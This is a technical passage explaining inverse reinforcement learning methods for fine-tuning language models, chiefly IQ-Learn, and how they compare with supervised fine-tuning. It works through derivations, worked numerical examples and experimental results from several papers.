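Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If the expert picks "yes" 90% of the time and the policy 70%, the total variation is 0.2. When rewards are limited to between −R and R, the best reward is R wherever the expert is more frequent than the policy and −R wherever it is less frequent, regardless of the size of the gap. Garg and colleagues implement the bound by limiting the size of Q to (R + log |A|)/(1 − γ), where |A| is the number of actions. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, R = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, the limit is about 1,130. Ordinary logits are far smaller, so the limit would hardly constrain a language model.

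The Wasserstein-1 distance is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. It suits robotics, where two motor commands can be nearly the same. Tokens have no obvious measure of closeness, so using this distance on text would first require choosing one, such as distance in the model's internal representation of words.

With the squared penalty, the best reward is (1 − ρ_policy/ρ_expert)/(2c). If c is 0.25, a choice the policy never makes has a reward of 2, a choice it makes exactly as often as the expert has a reward of 0, and a choice it makes ten times as often as the expert has a reward of −18. This matches how heavily the χ² divergence penalizes overused choices.

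The penalty can make the learned policy more random than the expert, because IQ-Learn minimises the distance to the expert minus the policy's entropy. Suppose a response is a single token and the expert writes "yes" 90% of the time and "no" 10%. Solving the equations gives a policy that writes "yes" 83% of the time with c = 0.25, 89% with c = 0.025, and 90% with no penalty. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the learned policy may stay close to the expert without matching it exactly. The strength of the penalty affects how varied the model's output is, which matters when comparing it with a model trained by SFT.

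On a simulated moon-landing task, with one demonstration and ten repetitions, the Jensen–Shannon, Hellinger and χ² divergences performed about equally well and KL did worse. Garg and colleagues report only χ² for their harder online tasks because Wasserstein-1 was more difficult to stabilise on them.

Cundy and Ermon use a mixture to keep the χ² divergence finite. Similarly, the practical version of IQ-Learn for continuous control applies the penalty to states the policy has visited as well as to expert data. *LS-IQ* (2023) analyses the squared penalty on a mixture of expert and policy data and shows that it minimises a bounded form of χ². It also finds that IQ-Learn's policy updates are inconsistent with a penalty on the mixture, and that IQ-Learn, despite having no discriminator, has a reward bias in how it values the end of an episode. This is the same kind of fault that made GAIL's summaries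 too long. *LS-IQ* corrects it by changing how the algorithm computes rewards from Q.

### Why a finite vocabulary helps

To compute V, we need to sum exp Q over all possible actions. A language model produces a logit for every token in its vocabulary at each step, so we can compute the sum exactly with almost no extra computation. A robot's motor command can take any value in a continuous range, so the sum becomes an integral, which usually has no usable formula.

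For continuous control, Garg and colleagues therefore bring back a separate policy network and again train two networks in turns. They improve Q while holding the policy fixed, then use an algorithm called soft actor-critic to move the policy towards the softmax of Q. They still call the method non-adversarial because the policy always moves towards a known target. An adversarial update would instead follow the slope of J, which can point away from the softmax where φ is decreasing. With a finite vocabulary, the softmax can be computed directly, so the second network is unnecessary.

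Text also has the advantage that the next state is certain. In a random environment, the squared penalty should apply to the average reward over next states, but a program usually has only one sampled next state. Suppose Q is 1, γ is 1, and V(s′) is equally likely to be 0 or 2. The average reward is 0, so the penalty should be 0. But each sample gives a reward of 1 or −1, and the square of either is 1, so the program would penalise randomness that the model can't control.

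One difficulty remains even with discrete actions. The value term involves only initial states, and Garg and colleagues found that a network can overfit there, lowering V(s₀) without learning sensible values elsewhere. They use the fact that the telescoping sum works for the occupancy measure of any policy:

(1 − γ)E[V(s₀)] = E[V(s) − γV(s′)]

The right-hand side can use pairs from the demonstrations, which keeps training offline, or an equal mix of demonstrations and the policy's own behaviour, which makes it online. Both give the same number in theory, but in practice the mix also trains the values of states that the expert never visited. Wulfmeier and colleagues apply the same telescoping argument to language models and get a loss with an explicit likelihood term.

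### Related ways of avoiding the contest

Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson (2019), in *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching*, had already used a telescoping sum to do without policy samples. Their method, ValueDICE, minimises the KL divergence averaged over the policy's state-action pairs. It learns a function ν(s,a), similar to a Q-function, and its objective is

log E_expert[exp(ν(s,a) − γν(s′,a′))] − (1 − γ)E[ν(s₀,a₀)]

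where the policy chooses a′ and a₀. This removes the discriminator and the separate reinforcement learning algorithm, but the contest remains, since ν minimises the objective while the policy maximises it. ValueDICE has no entropy bonus, so the best policy for a fixed ν puts all its probability on the action with the lowest ν. The next ν then has to correct that extreme policy. ValueDICE thus shows that a method can be offline and free of a discriminator while still being adversarial.

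ValueDICE's objective also contains the logarithm of an average, and estimates of it from small batches are biased. If exp(…) is 1 for half the data and 9 for the other half, the correct value is log 5, about 1.61. Batches of one example give log 1 or log 9, which average 1.10. Kostrikov and colleagues found that this bias made little difference in their experiments. Sun, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) nevertheless list it among ValueDICE's main faults in *SoftDICE for Imitation Learning*. They add that when demonstrations are scarce, ValueDICE mixes in data from earlier policies, which changes the problem it is solving. Garg and colleagues show how to minimise the same divergence in their framework without the logarithm, by setting φ(r) = −exp(−r).

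A simpler approach is to fix the reward in advance. *SQIL* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2019) gives a reward of 1 to every demonstrated step and 0 to every step the policy takes. Ordinary soft Q-learning then fits a Q-function to these rewards, with half of each batch drawn from the demonstrations and half from the policy's steps. The rewards encourage the policy to copy the expert's actions, and Q-learning passes some of their value back to states that lead to demonstrated ones. The method needs samples from the policy, but it has no discriminator or min-max problem. In the paper's experiments, it beat behavioural cloning and was competitive with GAIL.

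The fixed rewards become contradictory as the policy improves. If the policy learns to write exactly what the expert wrote, the same token earns 1 in the demonstration and 0 in the policy's sample, or 0.5 on average. Reddy and colleagues recommend stopping once the training error levels off. Garg and colleagues object that the method has no unique solution to converge to, because the reward depends on whether the sample came from the expert or the policy.

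SQIL's theory is closely related to IQ-Learn. Reddy and colleagues show that SQIL approximates behavioural cloning with an added penalty on the squared implicit reward, Q − γV(s′), an idea they adapted from Piot, Geist and Pietquin. Cloning alone puts no constraint on the rewards its Q-function implies. Reddy and colleagues motivate the penalty with a stronger claim, that cloning alone doesn't generally produce a valid soft Q-function for any reward. This is too strong, because IQ-Learn's correspondence between Q-functions and rewards makes any Q-function valid for the reward it implies.

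Arenz and Neumann keep the discriminator. Their reward, defined relative to the previous policy, is

log(ρ_expert/ρ_old) + log π_old(a|s)

where "old" refers to the policy whose samples trained the discriminator. Take the earlier case in which the expert writes "It is" 60% of the time and "It's" 40%, while the policy does the reverse. For "It is", the reward is log(0.6/0.4) + log 0.4 = log 0.6, and for "It's" it is log 0.4. The best policy with an entropy bonus is the softmax of these rewards, which is 60% and 40%. Complete optimisation therefore lands exactly on the expert in this example, although longer texts may need several rounds.

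The same formula explains why Arenz and Neumann count AIRL as non-adversarial. AIRL's discriminator subtracts log π(a|s) from a learned score. For an ideal discriminator, this difference equals log(ρ_expert/ρ_old), so the learned score must equal the reward above. AIRL also retains a useful reward after training, because the learned score is log π_expert(a|s) when the policy matches the expert.

Arenz and Neumann also designed an offline method, O-NAIL, which estimates Q much as ValueDICE does but replaces the adversarial policy update. On a simulated running robot, O-NAIL worked best with 10,000 policy steps and 1,000 Q-function steps per round, compared with 1 and 5 for ValueDICE. This supports the claim that the new reward tolerates large policy updates. O-NAIL also scored higher than ValueDICE, but Arenz and Neumann say they weren't trying to demonstrate a practical advantage. O-NAIL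 still alternates between training two networks, which IQ-Learn avoids when actions are discrete.

### Early results outside language

In 2021, Garg and colleagues tested IQ-Learn on simulated robots and video games. With one demonstration of a walking humanoid, it scored 5,227, compared with 5,313 for the expert, 645 for ValueDICE and 233 for GAIL. With ten demonstrations, behavioural cloning scored 2,057 and GAIL 372. On Atari games with 20 demonstrations each, IQ-Learn's scores were three to seven times those of earlier methods such as SQIL, on a scale where random play is 0 and the expert is 1.

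Ho and Ermon's own GAIL matched the expert on a humanoid task, so GAIL's near-total failure here may be due to the training settings or the implementation, which came from a public software library.

A small experiment isolates what the method gains by taking consequences into account. In a 100-step environment, the agent randomly lands half of the time in a state that its single demonstration never shows. Behavioural cloning scored 54 out of 100 because it had no information about what to do there. Online IQ-Learn and SQIL both scored 100 because they could discover that one action leads back to the demonstrated state. A language model that can't delete tokens has no such way back, so it can recover only if the network treats the new text as similar to something in the demonstrations.

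The recovered rewards also correlated with the true rewards. The correlation was 0.99 on a hopping robot, compared with 0.90 for GAIL and 0.72 for SQIL, and 0.67 on the video game Pong. Most language tasks have no true reward to compare against, so this check is possible only where a program can score the answer.

Chip design is closer to text than robotics is, because a program places components one at a time on a grid, so the actions are discrete and their results are deterministic. In *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?*, Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained IQ-Learn on 50 expert-assisted layouts of a single chip. They then computed the reward r = Q − γV(s′) and used it to train a separate policy with PPO. A reward trained on preferences for the expert's placement over a random one was better at picking out the expert's placement on the training chip, but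 the IQ-Learn reward was clearly better on a chip with a very different design.

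## How is a language model trained this way, and what is gained over ordinary fine-tuning?

The IQ-Learn objective J* depends only on quantities that a language model already computes: its logits and their log-sum-exp. Wulfmeier and colleagues used it to fine-tune language models on fixed demonstrations, without sampling any text or adding a second network. Their loss for one demonstrated token is

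−log π(a|s) + λ(V(s) + log π(a|s) − γV(s′))²

The first term is the ordinary SFT loss and the second is a penalty of strength λ, so setting λ to 0 gives SFT. The expression in brackets is the implicit reward, Q(s,a) − γV(s′), because V(s) + log π(a|s) equals Q(s,a). Wulfmeier and colleagues call the penalty a temporal-difference term because it compares the value of the text before and after a token. The penalty is zero when the token's log-probability equals the change in value, γV(s′) − V(s).

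### Deriving the loss

With a squared penalty of strength λ, J* averages r − λr² over the demonstrations and subtracts a term for the value of the prompts. The telescoping argument replaces that term with the average of V(s) − γV(s′) over the same demonstrations. Since

r − (V(s) − γV(s′)) = Q(s,a) − V(s) = log π(a|s)

J* becomes the average of log π(a|s) − λr², which training maximises. Garg and colleagues gave this offline form in 2021 in terms of Q. Wulfmeier and colleagues later rederived it with the policy and V as the unknowns, which makes the link to SFT explicit, and tested it on language.

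Their derivation has a sign error in f*, the convex conjugate of the χ² divergence, which is used to replace the divergence with a maximisation over rewards. The paper gives f*(t) = −t²/4 + t, so the term f*(−r) + r in the loss would equal −r²/4, and the loss would fall without limit as the rewards grew. *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard conjugate, t²/4 + t, which makes the term +r²/4. The printed version has the same form as Garg and colleagues' φ, which equals −f*(−r), so the likely cause is a mix-up between the two functions.

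The final loss has the correct sign but omits a factor of one quarter. The algebra gives a penalty of strength λ/4, where λ is the weight of the entropy bonus, so λ = 0.1 in the printed loss corresponds to an entropy weight of 0.4. The omission doesn't affect the experiments, because λ is a tunable setting.

Wulfmeier and colleagues motivate the method by noting that IRL matches the states the expert visits as well as the expert's actions. This matters less for text, where the state consists of the earlier tokens. Under the KL divergence, matching both states and actions just gives the SFT loss with later tokens discounted. The squared penalty is therefore what distinguishes IQ-Learn from SFT here.

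### What the penalty changes

In the earlier example, the demonstrated response "A EOS" had an SFT loss of 0.959, and its two tokens had implicit rewards of 0.449 and 1. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × (0.449² + 1²) = 0.120, so the total loss is 1.079.

The penalty also depends on the level of the logits, although all three rows below describe the same policy:

| Change to the logits | SFT loss | Penalty | Total |
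|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.959 | 0.120 | 1.079 |
| Subtract 1.449 at the prompt and 1 after A | 0.959 | 0 | 0.959 |
| Add 10 after A | 0.959 | 21.222 | 22.181 |

The second row shows that the model can remove the penalty without changing its behaviour. This is possible whenever a prompt has only one demonstrated response. Working backwards from the last token, the model can set each V so that every reward is zero.

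When a prompt has several demonstrated responses and γ = 1, their rewards can all be zero only if the model gives each response the same total probability, so the penalty pulls these probabilities together. In the earlier example of an expert who writes "yes" 90% of the time and "no" 10%, the best policy writes "yes" 87% of the time with λ = 0.1, 78% with λ = 0.5 and 73% with λ = 1. The penalty therefore makes the model more varied, but only among choices that appear in the demonstrations, because tokens that the expert never uses still get zero probability.

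XSUM and GSM8K, two of the datasets in the experiments, pair each training prompt with a single response. A model that could set its logits independently at each state would therefore learn the same policy from this loss as from SFT. A real network uses the same weights for every text and can't adjust the logits at each state separately, so the penalty still affects its training.

The SFT gradient pushes each demonstrated token's logit up with strength 1 and pushes every logit down in proportion to its probability. The penalty changes the strength of the upward push to 1 − 2λr, where r is the token's implicit reward. With λ = 0.1, a token with a reward of 1 gets a push of 0.8, and the push reverses when the reward exceeds 5. The downward push depends in the same way on the reward of the previous token. The penalty may keep the network from becoming overconfident, but theory alone doesn't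 show that the resulting text is better.

Like behavioural cloning, the loss covers only states that appear in the demonstrations, so any benefit after a mistake has to come from generalisation.

### The training procedure

The offline method runs as follows.

1. Take a pretrained model and treat its logits as Q-values.
2. Train briefly on likelihood alone, with λ = 0.
3. Turn on the penalty. One pass through the model gives the logits at every position of a demonstration. From these, compute the log-probability of each demonstrated token and the value V at each position. The V at the next position serves as V(s′).
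4. Set V(s′) to zero after the end marker.
5. Average the loss over the batch, take a gradient step and repeat.

The first step may give V initial values that are far off, as in the last row of the table above, because pretraining determines the differences between logits but not their level. Wulfmeier and colleagues mention two remedies, adding an extra KL penalty and representing V separately from the differences between actions, but they found that training was stable without either.

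The warm-up in step 2 follows Cundy and Ermon and the TextGAIL paper. The training settings list 2,000 warm-up steps, though these may be steps over which the learning rate gradually increases.

The zero in step 4 follows Garg and colleagues. *LS-IQ* found a bias in how IQ-Learn values endings, but Wulfmeier and colleagues report that learning the end value, as Cundy and Ermon did, didn't improve their own results. This may be because the likelihood term already teaches the model where responses end.

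The settings table doesn't give a value for γ. For λ, the most detailed evidence comes from a test on English-to-German translation. It used a small version of PaLM 2 called Gecko and the WMT22 dataset of 285 million examples. The scores are BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation:

| λ | BLEU, development set | BLEU, test set |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (SFT) | 26.92 | 32.34 |
| 0.05 | 29.14 | 34.84 |
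| 0.1 | 28.93 | 34.51 |
| 0.3 | 29.07 | 34.79 |
| 0.5 | 29.20 | 34.63 |
| 0.7 | 28.89 | 35.68 |
| 0.9 | 28.89 | 34.35 |
| 1.0 | 28.92 | 33.69 |

Setting λ = 0.05 gives almost all of the gain on the development set, and larger values change the score by no more than about 0.3. Selecting λ on the development set gives 0.5, which beats SFT by 2.29 points on the test set. (The paper's text gives the gain as up to 2.16.) The table has no error bars, so the differences between nonzero values of λ may be noise. These results suggest starting with a small λ and not spending much effort on tuning it.

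Tracking the likelihood and the penalty separately during training is useful because a high penalty with a normal likelihood may mean only that the logits are at the wrong level. The value at the prompt, V(s₀), measures that level directly. Wang and colleagues found that V(s₀) rose quickly in ordinary SFT and settled within about 150 steps, so even a short warm-up may bring V closer to a stable level. None of these quantities measures text quality, so developers also need to check task scores, response length and diversity on held-out prompts at several points during training.

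### How the experiments compared the methods

Wulfmeier and colleagues, then all at Google DeepMind, fine-tuned all the weights of models with between 250 million and 3 billion parameters:

- The T5 models came in three sizes, base, large and XL. The tasks were the XSUM summaries and the GSM8K maths problems, and each experiment used three random seeds.
- The PaLM 2 model was Gecko. The tasks were GSM8K, WMT22 and TLDR, which asks for summaries of online posts.

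They scored summaries with ROUGE, which counts the words or word pairs shared with a reference summary, and maths answers by the percentage correct. They measured diversity with Self-BLEU, where a lower score means more varied outputs. They also plotted the entropy of the T5 models' token probabilities on XSUM.

The T5 experiments compared IQ-Learn with SFT, GAIL and SFT with an entropy bonus. This last baseline minimises −log π(a|s) − λH(π(·|s)) at each demonstrated token. It tests whether rewarding spread-out probabilities alone would give the same benefits as IQ-Learn. The PaLM 2 experiments compared only SFT and IQ-Learn, with a single λ per task, and varied the sampling temperature instead.

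### Task scores and diversity

Wulfmeier and colleagues describe the gains in task performance on T5 as small but notable. They report clearer improvements on maths than on summaries, and suggest that IRL makes better use of the structure that worked solutions share. Compared with SFT, IRL increased diversity more markedly than it raised task scores. Larger models scored higher but produced more repetitive output, which made the trade-off between quality and diversity more important.

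The T5 scores and most of the PaLM 2 scores appear only in plots, so it is hard to state the size of a typical gain or compare it with results from other papers. The main exception is the translation table, which has no measure of diversity.

Adding an entropy bonus to SFT hurt performance. On GSM8K, accuracy dropped sharply as the bonus increased. On XSUM, a weight of 0.1 degraded T5-Large's output so much that the results fell outside the plot, and the same happened with GAIL.

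A short calculation helps explain this failure. Suppose the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens and the expert always writes the same token in some state. With a weight of 0.1, the best policy for SFT with the bonus gives about 17% of the probability to the other tokens, spread evenly. At that rate, a 25-token summary has about a 1% chance of containing none of these stray tokens. With a weight of 0.05, they get less than 0.01% of the probability at each step. In states like this, doubling the weight from 0.05 to 0.1 takes the bonus from almost harmless to destructive.

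With IQ-Learn's penalty, unlike with an entropy bonus, the best policy gives no probability to tokens that the expert never uses. This difference supports Wulfmeier and colleagues' claim that IQ-Learn adds diversity more effectively than the bonus. But it also makes the bonus a weak baseline, so beating the bonus doesn't show that IQ-Learn is better than other ways to increase diversity.

Varying the temperature gives a fairer comparison, as Caccia and colleagues showed with GANs. On PaLM 2, IQ-Learn scored higher than SFT on all three tasks at low temperatures. At lower levels of accuracy, SFT sometimes offered the better trade-off. Wulfmeier and colleagues say that IQ-Learn also outperformed SFT on T5 at varying temperatures.

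They add that IQ-Learn made PaLM 2 less dependent on beam search, a decoding method that keeps several partial responses and returns the most probable complete one. They attribute this to the penalty passing information along the sequence during training. The translation scores in the table above use beam search with four candidates, so IQ-Learn's advantage there holds even with beam search.

### Small datasets and overfitting

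Wulfmeier and colleagues also trained T5-base on subsets of XSUM and GSM8K. On GSM8K, IQ-Learn kept its advantage at every dataset size. On the smallest subsets of XSUM, SFT's scores fell as training continued, a sign of overfitting, but IQ-Learn's did not. The entropy bonus did not give the same protection, and it reduced task performance.

This finding is useful because many fine-tuning datasets are small. But the penalty doesn't rule out memorisation. When each prompt has one response, the loss reaches its minimum when the model gives that response a probability of 1 and shifts its logits to make every reward zero. Any protection against memorisation must therefore come from the path the network takes during training. Stopping SFT at its peak would also prevent the decline, and the paper gives no figure for how far IQ-Learn exceeds that peak.

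They also report larger gains on small datasets and on datasets with longer responses, and connect this to compounding errors. But datasets differ in many other ways, so a direct test would vary response length within a single task.

The claim of overfitting on WMT22 is harder to interpret. SFT's performance on it declined during training, so Wulfmeier and colleagues used early stopping to choose the checkpoints for both methods. With the listed batch size of 16, one pass through the 285 million examples takes about 18 million updates, and finishing in a week would require roughly 30 updates per second. The PaLM 2 runs took less than a week, so the model probably didn't complete one pass and is unlikely to have memorised examples by seeing them repeatedly.

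The translation gain may partly reflect an undertuned SFT baseline. The paper lists the same learning rate, 0.0001, for SFT and IQ-Learn, and doesn't report a separate search for the best SFT rate. If that rate was too high for SFT, even a small penalty on the logits might have stabilised training, which would fit the large jump between λ = 0 and λ = 0.05.

### Training cost

Wulfmeier and colleagues timed a single update of each method, in milliseconds:

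| | T5-base | T5-large | T5-XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT update | 189 | 422 | 1,031 |
| IQ-Learn update | 196 | 606 | 1,355 |
| GAIL update | 451 | 1,064 | 1,410 |
| Sampling, added for online methods | 443 | 1,345 | 1,823 |

An IQ-Learn update took 4% longer than an SFT update on T5-base, 44% longer on T5-large and 31% longer on T5-XL. The offline method probably adds less time than these figures suggest. Wulfmeier and colleagues note that SFT used smaller batches, because they added online samples to the batches for the IRL methods, and an offline run doesn't need those samples. IQ-Learn's extra arithmetic should be minor, since the softmax already requires a sum over the whole vocabulary.

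GAIL is much slower to train than offline IQ-Learn because it needs new samples. On T5-large, one GAIL update plus sampling took 2,409 milliseconds, about four times as long as an offline IQ-Learn update. Online IQ-Learn, which mixes in the model's own text, takes the same extra time for sampling.

The times depend on the hardware and the code, and don't show how many updates each method needs. The T5 runs took from about three days to two weeks on Google's TPU v3 chips, but the paper doesn't give separate times for each method.

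### How far does the evidence extend?

The models Wulfmeier and colleagues used were first described in 2020 and 2023, and were already small when the work appeared at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, in 2024. The tasks have short or fairly predictable answers. All the quality scores are automatic, and ROUGE and BLEU measure overlap with a reference, so they can give a low score to a good answer that uses different words. Wulfmeier and colleagues acknowledge that their diversity measures, Self-BLEU and entropy, provide little evidence about whether greater diversity would help in later stages of training.

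No independent replication of the language experiments seems to have appeared by October 2026. *Beyond Imitation* uses the same theory and tests models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, but it compares its method only with SFT and two self-training methods, not with the penalised IQ-Learn loss. So it doesn't show whether the penalty improves on SFT at that scale.

Wang and colleagues ran the closest larger test, training Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on 200,000 conversations with a loss derived from the χ² divergence. Their penalty applies to the reward of the whole response, measured relative to the pretrained model, instead of to the reward of each token. The printed formula omits the −V(s₀) term in their derivation, so the exact loss they used is unclear. They then trained each model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse responses without a separate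 reward model.

On AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a language model compares responses with those of a reference model, the χ² loss was slightly worse immediately after fine-tuning. Llama's win rate, adjusted for response length, was 5.1%, compared with 6.3% for ordinary SFT. Mistral's was 6.2%, compared with 6.7%. After DPO, the order reversed:

| Fine-tuning loss | Llama-3-8B after DPO | Mistral-7B after DPO |
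|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 19.4% | 21.5% |
| χ² loss | 20.1% | 23.1% |

Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the penalty keeps the model closer to its pretrained state, making it a better starting point for preference training. The differences are small, and the paper reports no repeated runs for them. On a second benchmark, Arena-Hard, the gain after DPO was 3.6 points for Llama and 0.2 for Mistral.

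The learning rate had a larger effect than the choice of loss. Lowering the SFT learning rate from 0.00002 to 0.000001 raised Mistral's AlpacaEval 2 score after DPO from 15.6% to 21.5%. Switching to the χ² loss then added 1.6 points. Any new comparison between IQ-Learn and SFT would need to tune the learning rate separately for each. Otherwise, a badly chosen learning rate for one method could make the other look better than it is.

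Research on newer models supports the concern about diversity. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to play several variants of a game and measured the diversity of its moves. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 0.8 increased the diversity score by 0.727 in the original model, but by only 0.088 after SFT. Changing the sampling settings therefore couldn't undo the narrowing. In *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), Mistral-12B often repeated nearly the same joke after ordinary fine-tuning. The paper compares the ordinary loss with an alternative called TOFU, so IQ-Learn would now also have to compete with other losses aimed at diversity.

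Tests of these methods also need to cover the later stages of training. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared fine-tuning objectives on Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The models that scored best after fine-tuning weren't consistently the best after reinforcement learning. More diverse outputs could help at that stage, because reinforcement learning can reinforce a good answer only if the model sometimes produces it. Wulfmeier and colleagues leave this question to future work. They found that rewards from the online version correlated with task scores, but didn't train a new policy on those rewards.

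## Is ordinary fine-tuning already a method of this kind?

Wulfmeier and colleagues' loss reduces to SFT when λ is 0. *Beyond Imitation* argues that SFT is already inverse reinforcement learning. On this view, maximising the likelihood of demonstrations also maximises IQ-Learn's objective, and the finished model's logits contain a reward for every token. The algebra is correct and holds more widely than the paper states. But we can learn less about rewards from it than it seems, because SFT is equivalent to the version of IQ-Learn that puts no restriction on them.

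### The proof

Take J* without a penalty, so that φ(r) = r, and set γ to 1. For a demonstrated response of n tokens, the objective is

J* = Σₜ [Q(sₜ,aₜ) − V(sₜ₊₁)] − V(s₀)

averaged over the demonstrations. The proof in *Beyond Imitation* then takes three steps.

1. Add and subtract V(sₜ) inside the sum. Each term becomes [Q(sₜ,aₜ) − V(sₜ)] + [V(sₜ) − V(sₜ₊₁)].
2. Replace the first bracket with log π(aₜ|sₜ), which equals it by the softmax formula.
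3. Add up the second brackets. They telescope to V(s₀) − V(sₙ). The V(s₀) cancels the last term of J*, and V(sₙ) is zero because the response has ended.

Only Σₜ log π(aₜ|sₜ) remains, which is what SFT maximises. This is why the objective and the log-likelihood both came to −0.959 in the two-token example. The two are equal for any logits, including those of a half-trained model, so they also have the same gradients.

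The zero in step 3 matters when a program cuts off a long demonstration at a maximum length. If the program computes V(sₙ) from the logits at the cut, the objective becomes the log-likelihood minus V(sₙ), and training can raise it without limit by lowering every logit at the cut. *Beyond Imitation* avoids this by treating the cut as the end of the demonstration.

The paper's derivation of J* has a gap. It drops the policy's expected reward on the grounds that this term cancels when the policy matches the expert. The cancellation holds only at the solution, but J* has to be correct for every Q reached during training. The telescoping sum that Garg and colleagues apply to the policy's own text fills this gap and gives the same J*.

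### Does the identity need γ = 1?

*Beyond Imitation* claims the equivalence only for γ = 1. It also holds for smaller values, provided that the averages use the expert's occupancy measure. The telescoping identity from Garg and colleagues then replaces (1 − γ)E[V(s₀)] with E_expert[V(s) − γV(s′)], which gives

J* = E_expert[Q(s,a) − γV(s′)] − E_expert[V(s) − γV(s′)] = E_expert[log π(a|s)]

The result is a log-likelihood in which the token at step t has weight γᵗ. With γ = 0.99, the token at step 100 counts 37% as much as the first, and the token at step 500 counts 0.7% as much. Ordinary SFT weights all tokens equally. If the model could set its logits separately in each state, the weights wouldn't matter, because the best choice in every state would still be to match the expert's frequencies. A real network shares parameters across states, so it has to trade off accuracy between tokens,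 and discounting favours those early in the response.

The proviso about occupancy matters in practice because, without it, training can keep raising the objective forever without changing the policy. Take the two-token example with γ = 0.9. With weights of 1 and 0.9 on the two tokens, J* (without its factor of 1 − γ) and the weighted log-likelihood are both −0.904. If a program weights the two tokens equally but still subtracts V(s₀), the objective is −0.804, and adding 10 to every logit after A raises it to 0.196 with no change in the policy. The offline loss that Wulfmeier and colleagues use does not have this fault, because its values cancel one token at a time, whatever the weights.

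### A second route, through total variation

Wang and colleagues reach SFT from a different starting point. They minimise a divergence between the policy and the expert, plus β times the KL divergence from the policy to the base model (the model before fine-tuning). They use this KL term instead of the entropy bonus because the bonus spreads probability over the whole vocabulary, which could damage what the model learned in pretraining.

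Every divergence of this family has the form E_expert[f(ρ_policy/ρ_expert)] for some convex function f. Its convex conjugate, f*(t) = max over x of {xt − f(x)}, lets them rewrite the problem as a search for a reward that maximises E_expert[−f*(−r)] − V(s₀). They then choose total variation and give its conjugate as f*(t) = t, which leaves E_expert[r] − V(s₀). For a complete response y to a prompt x, the reward and its best policy satisfy

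r = β log(π(y|x)/π_base(y|x)) + V(s₀) − V(end)

Substituting this cancels V(s₀). Training can't change π_base or the value after the sequence ends, so it only maximises β log π(y|x), which is SFT again.

The choice between entropy and the base model therefore does not affect the result. The KL divergence from a policy to a uniform one is a constant per token minus the policy's entropy, so using entropy is equivalent to using a base model that picks tokens uniformly at random. The derivation by Wulfmeier and colleagues gives the same result. Before they choose a divergence, their loss contains f*(−r) + r, which is zero when f*(t) = t, so only the likelihood remains.

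### Is a linear conjugate still a divergence?

Total variation has the conjugate f*(t) = t only for t between −½ and ½. Garg and colleagues list the same formula but add that the reward must stay in that range. Wang and colleagues omit this limit, and the rewards in SFT don't stay within it.

A single-token response shows the difference. Suppose the expert writes "yes" 90% of the time and "no" 10%, the base model gives each word 50%, and β is 1. To move the policy from 50% to 90% "yes", the rewards for the two words have to differ by log 9, about 2.2. Under total variation they can differ by at most 1, so the policy that minimises total variation plus the KL term writes "yes" only 73% of the time, whereas SFT gives 90%. The two agree in this example only when β is below about 0.46, where the KL term is too weak to move the policy away from the expert's 90%.

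Without the limit, the conjugate f*(t) = t belongs to a function f that is 0 when ρ_policy/ρ_expert is 1 and infinite everywhere else. This meets the formal definition of a divergence if infinite values are allowed, but it is useless as a measure of distance because a nearly right policy is infinitely far from the expert, just like an entirely wrong one. It requires the policy to match the expert exactly, which is what Ho and Ermon found for IRL with no penalty on rewards. IQ-Learn approaches the same constraint as its squared penalty shrinks, because a penalty of cr² gives the χ² divergence a weight of 1/(4c).

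Expected log-likelihood is still a sensible measure of progress in SFT, because it equals minus the KL divergence from expert to policy, minus the expert's entropy, which is fixed. So when the network can't match the expert exactly, the SFT optimum is the policy with the smallest KL divergence from the expert. SFT is thus a special case of IQ-Learn in that the objectives are identical, but Wang and colleagues misidentify the divergence as total variation.

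*Beyond Imitation* also bounds the error in the recovered reward by the error in the policy divided by μ, where μ measures how strongly the penalty curves. SFT corresponds to no penalty, so μ is zero and the bound is infinite.

The proof's second problem is that it assumes the policy at the solution matches the expert exactly, even with a penalty. With a squared penalty, an exact match would force the solution's reward to be zero everywhere, and the best policy under a zero reward picks tokens at random. A corrected theorem would compare the policy with the solution's policy instead of the expert's. It would still need a penalty, so it wouldn't cover SFT.

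### The test of lower learning rates

In Wang and colleagues' derivation, the log π_base term has no gradient, so nothing in the SFT loss holds the model near its base. They propose to compensate with a lower learning rate. They compared publicly released checkpoints, trained at the common SFT learning rate of 0.00002, with their own models, trained at 0.000005 for Llama-3-8B and 0.000001 for Mistral-7B. They kept the settings for preference training unchanged.

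| Benchmark | Llama, usual rate | Llama, lower rate | Mistral, usual rate | Mistral, lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 after SFT | 5.8% | 6.3% | 5.7% | 6.7% |
| AlpacaEval 2 after DPO | 17.3% | 19.4% | 15.6% | 21.5% |
| Arena-Hard after DPO | 19.7% | 21.1% | 11.7% | 21.6% |

Mistral's AlpacaEval 2 score after DPO, not adjusted for response length, rose from 12.5% to 16.7%. The lower rate also helped on AlpacaEval 2 with SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model. But Mistral's Arena-Hard score after SimPO fell from 22.6% to 14.9%, so the benefit depends on the training that follows.

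These results are good evidence that a learning rate of 0.00002 was too high for DPO on these models, although the released checkpoints may differ from the new ones in more than the learning rate. They are weaker evidence for the theory, because a lower rate can help for reasons unrelated to a missing KL term, such as less forgetting or less noise in the updates. Lowering the rate also isn't equivalent to adding that term, since it changes how far the model moves in a fixed number of steps but not the minimum of the loss. A more direct test would add an explicit KL penalty to SFT and tune the learning rate with and without it.

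The alternative losses come closer to such a test, because their gradients do depend on the base model. The χ² loss gave small gains after DPO. A loss based on the squared Hellinger divergence, which compares the square roots of the probabilities, followed a similar pattern, scoring below SFT on AlpacaEval 2 before DPO and above it afterwards (19.6% for Llama and 23.6% for Mistral). On Arena-Hard after DPO, it scored 1.2 points below SFT for Llama and 0.4 points above for Mistral. These mixed results don't settle whether the missing KL term matters.

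### What SFT leaves undetermined

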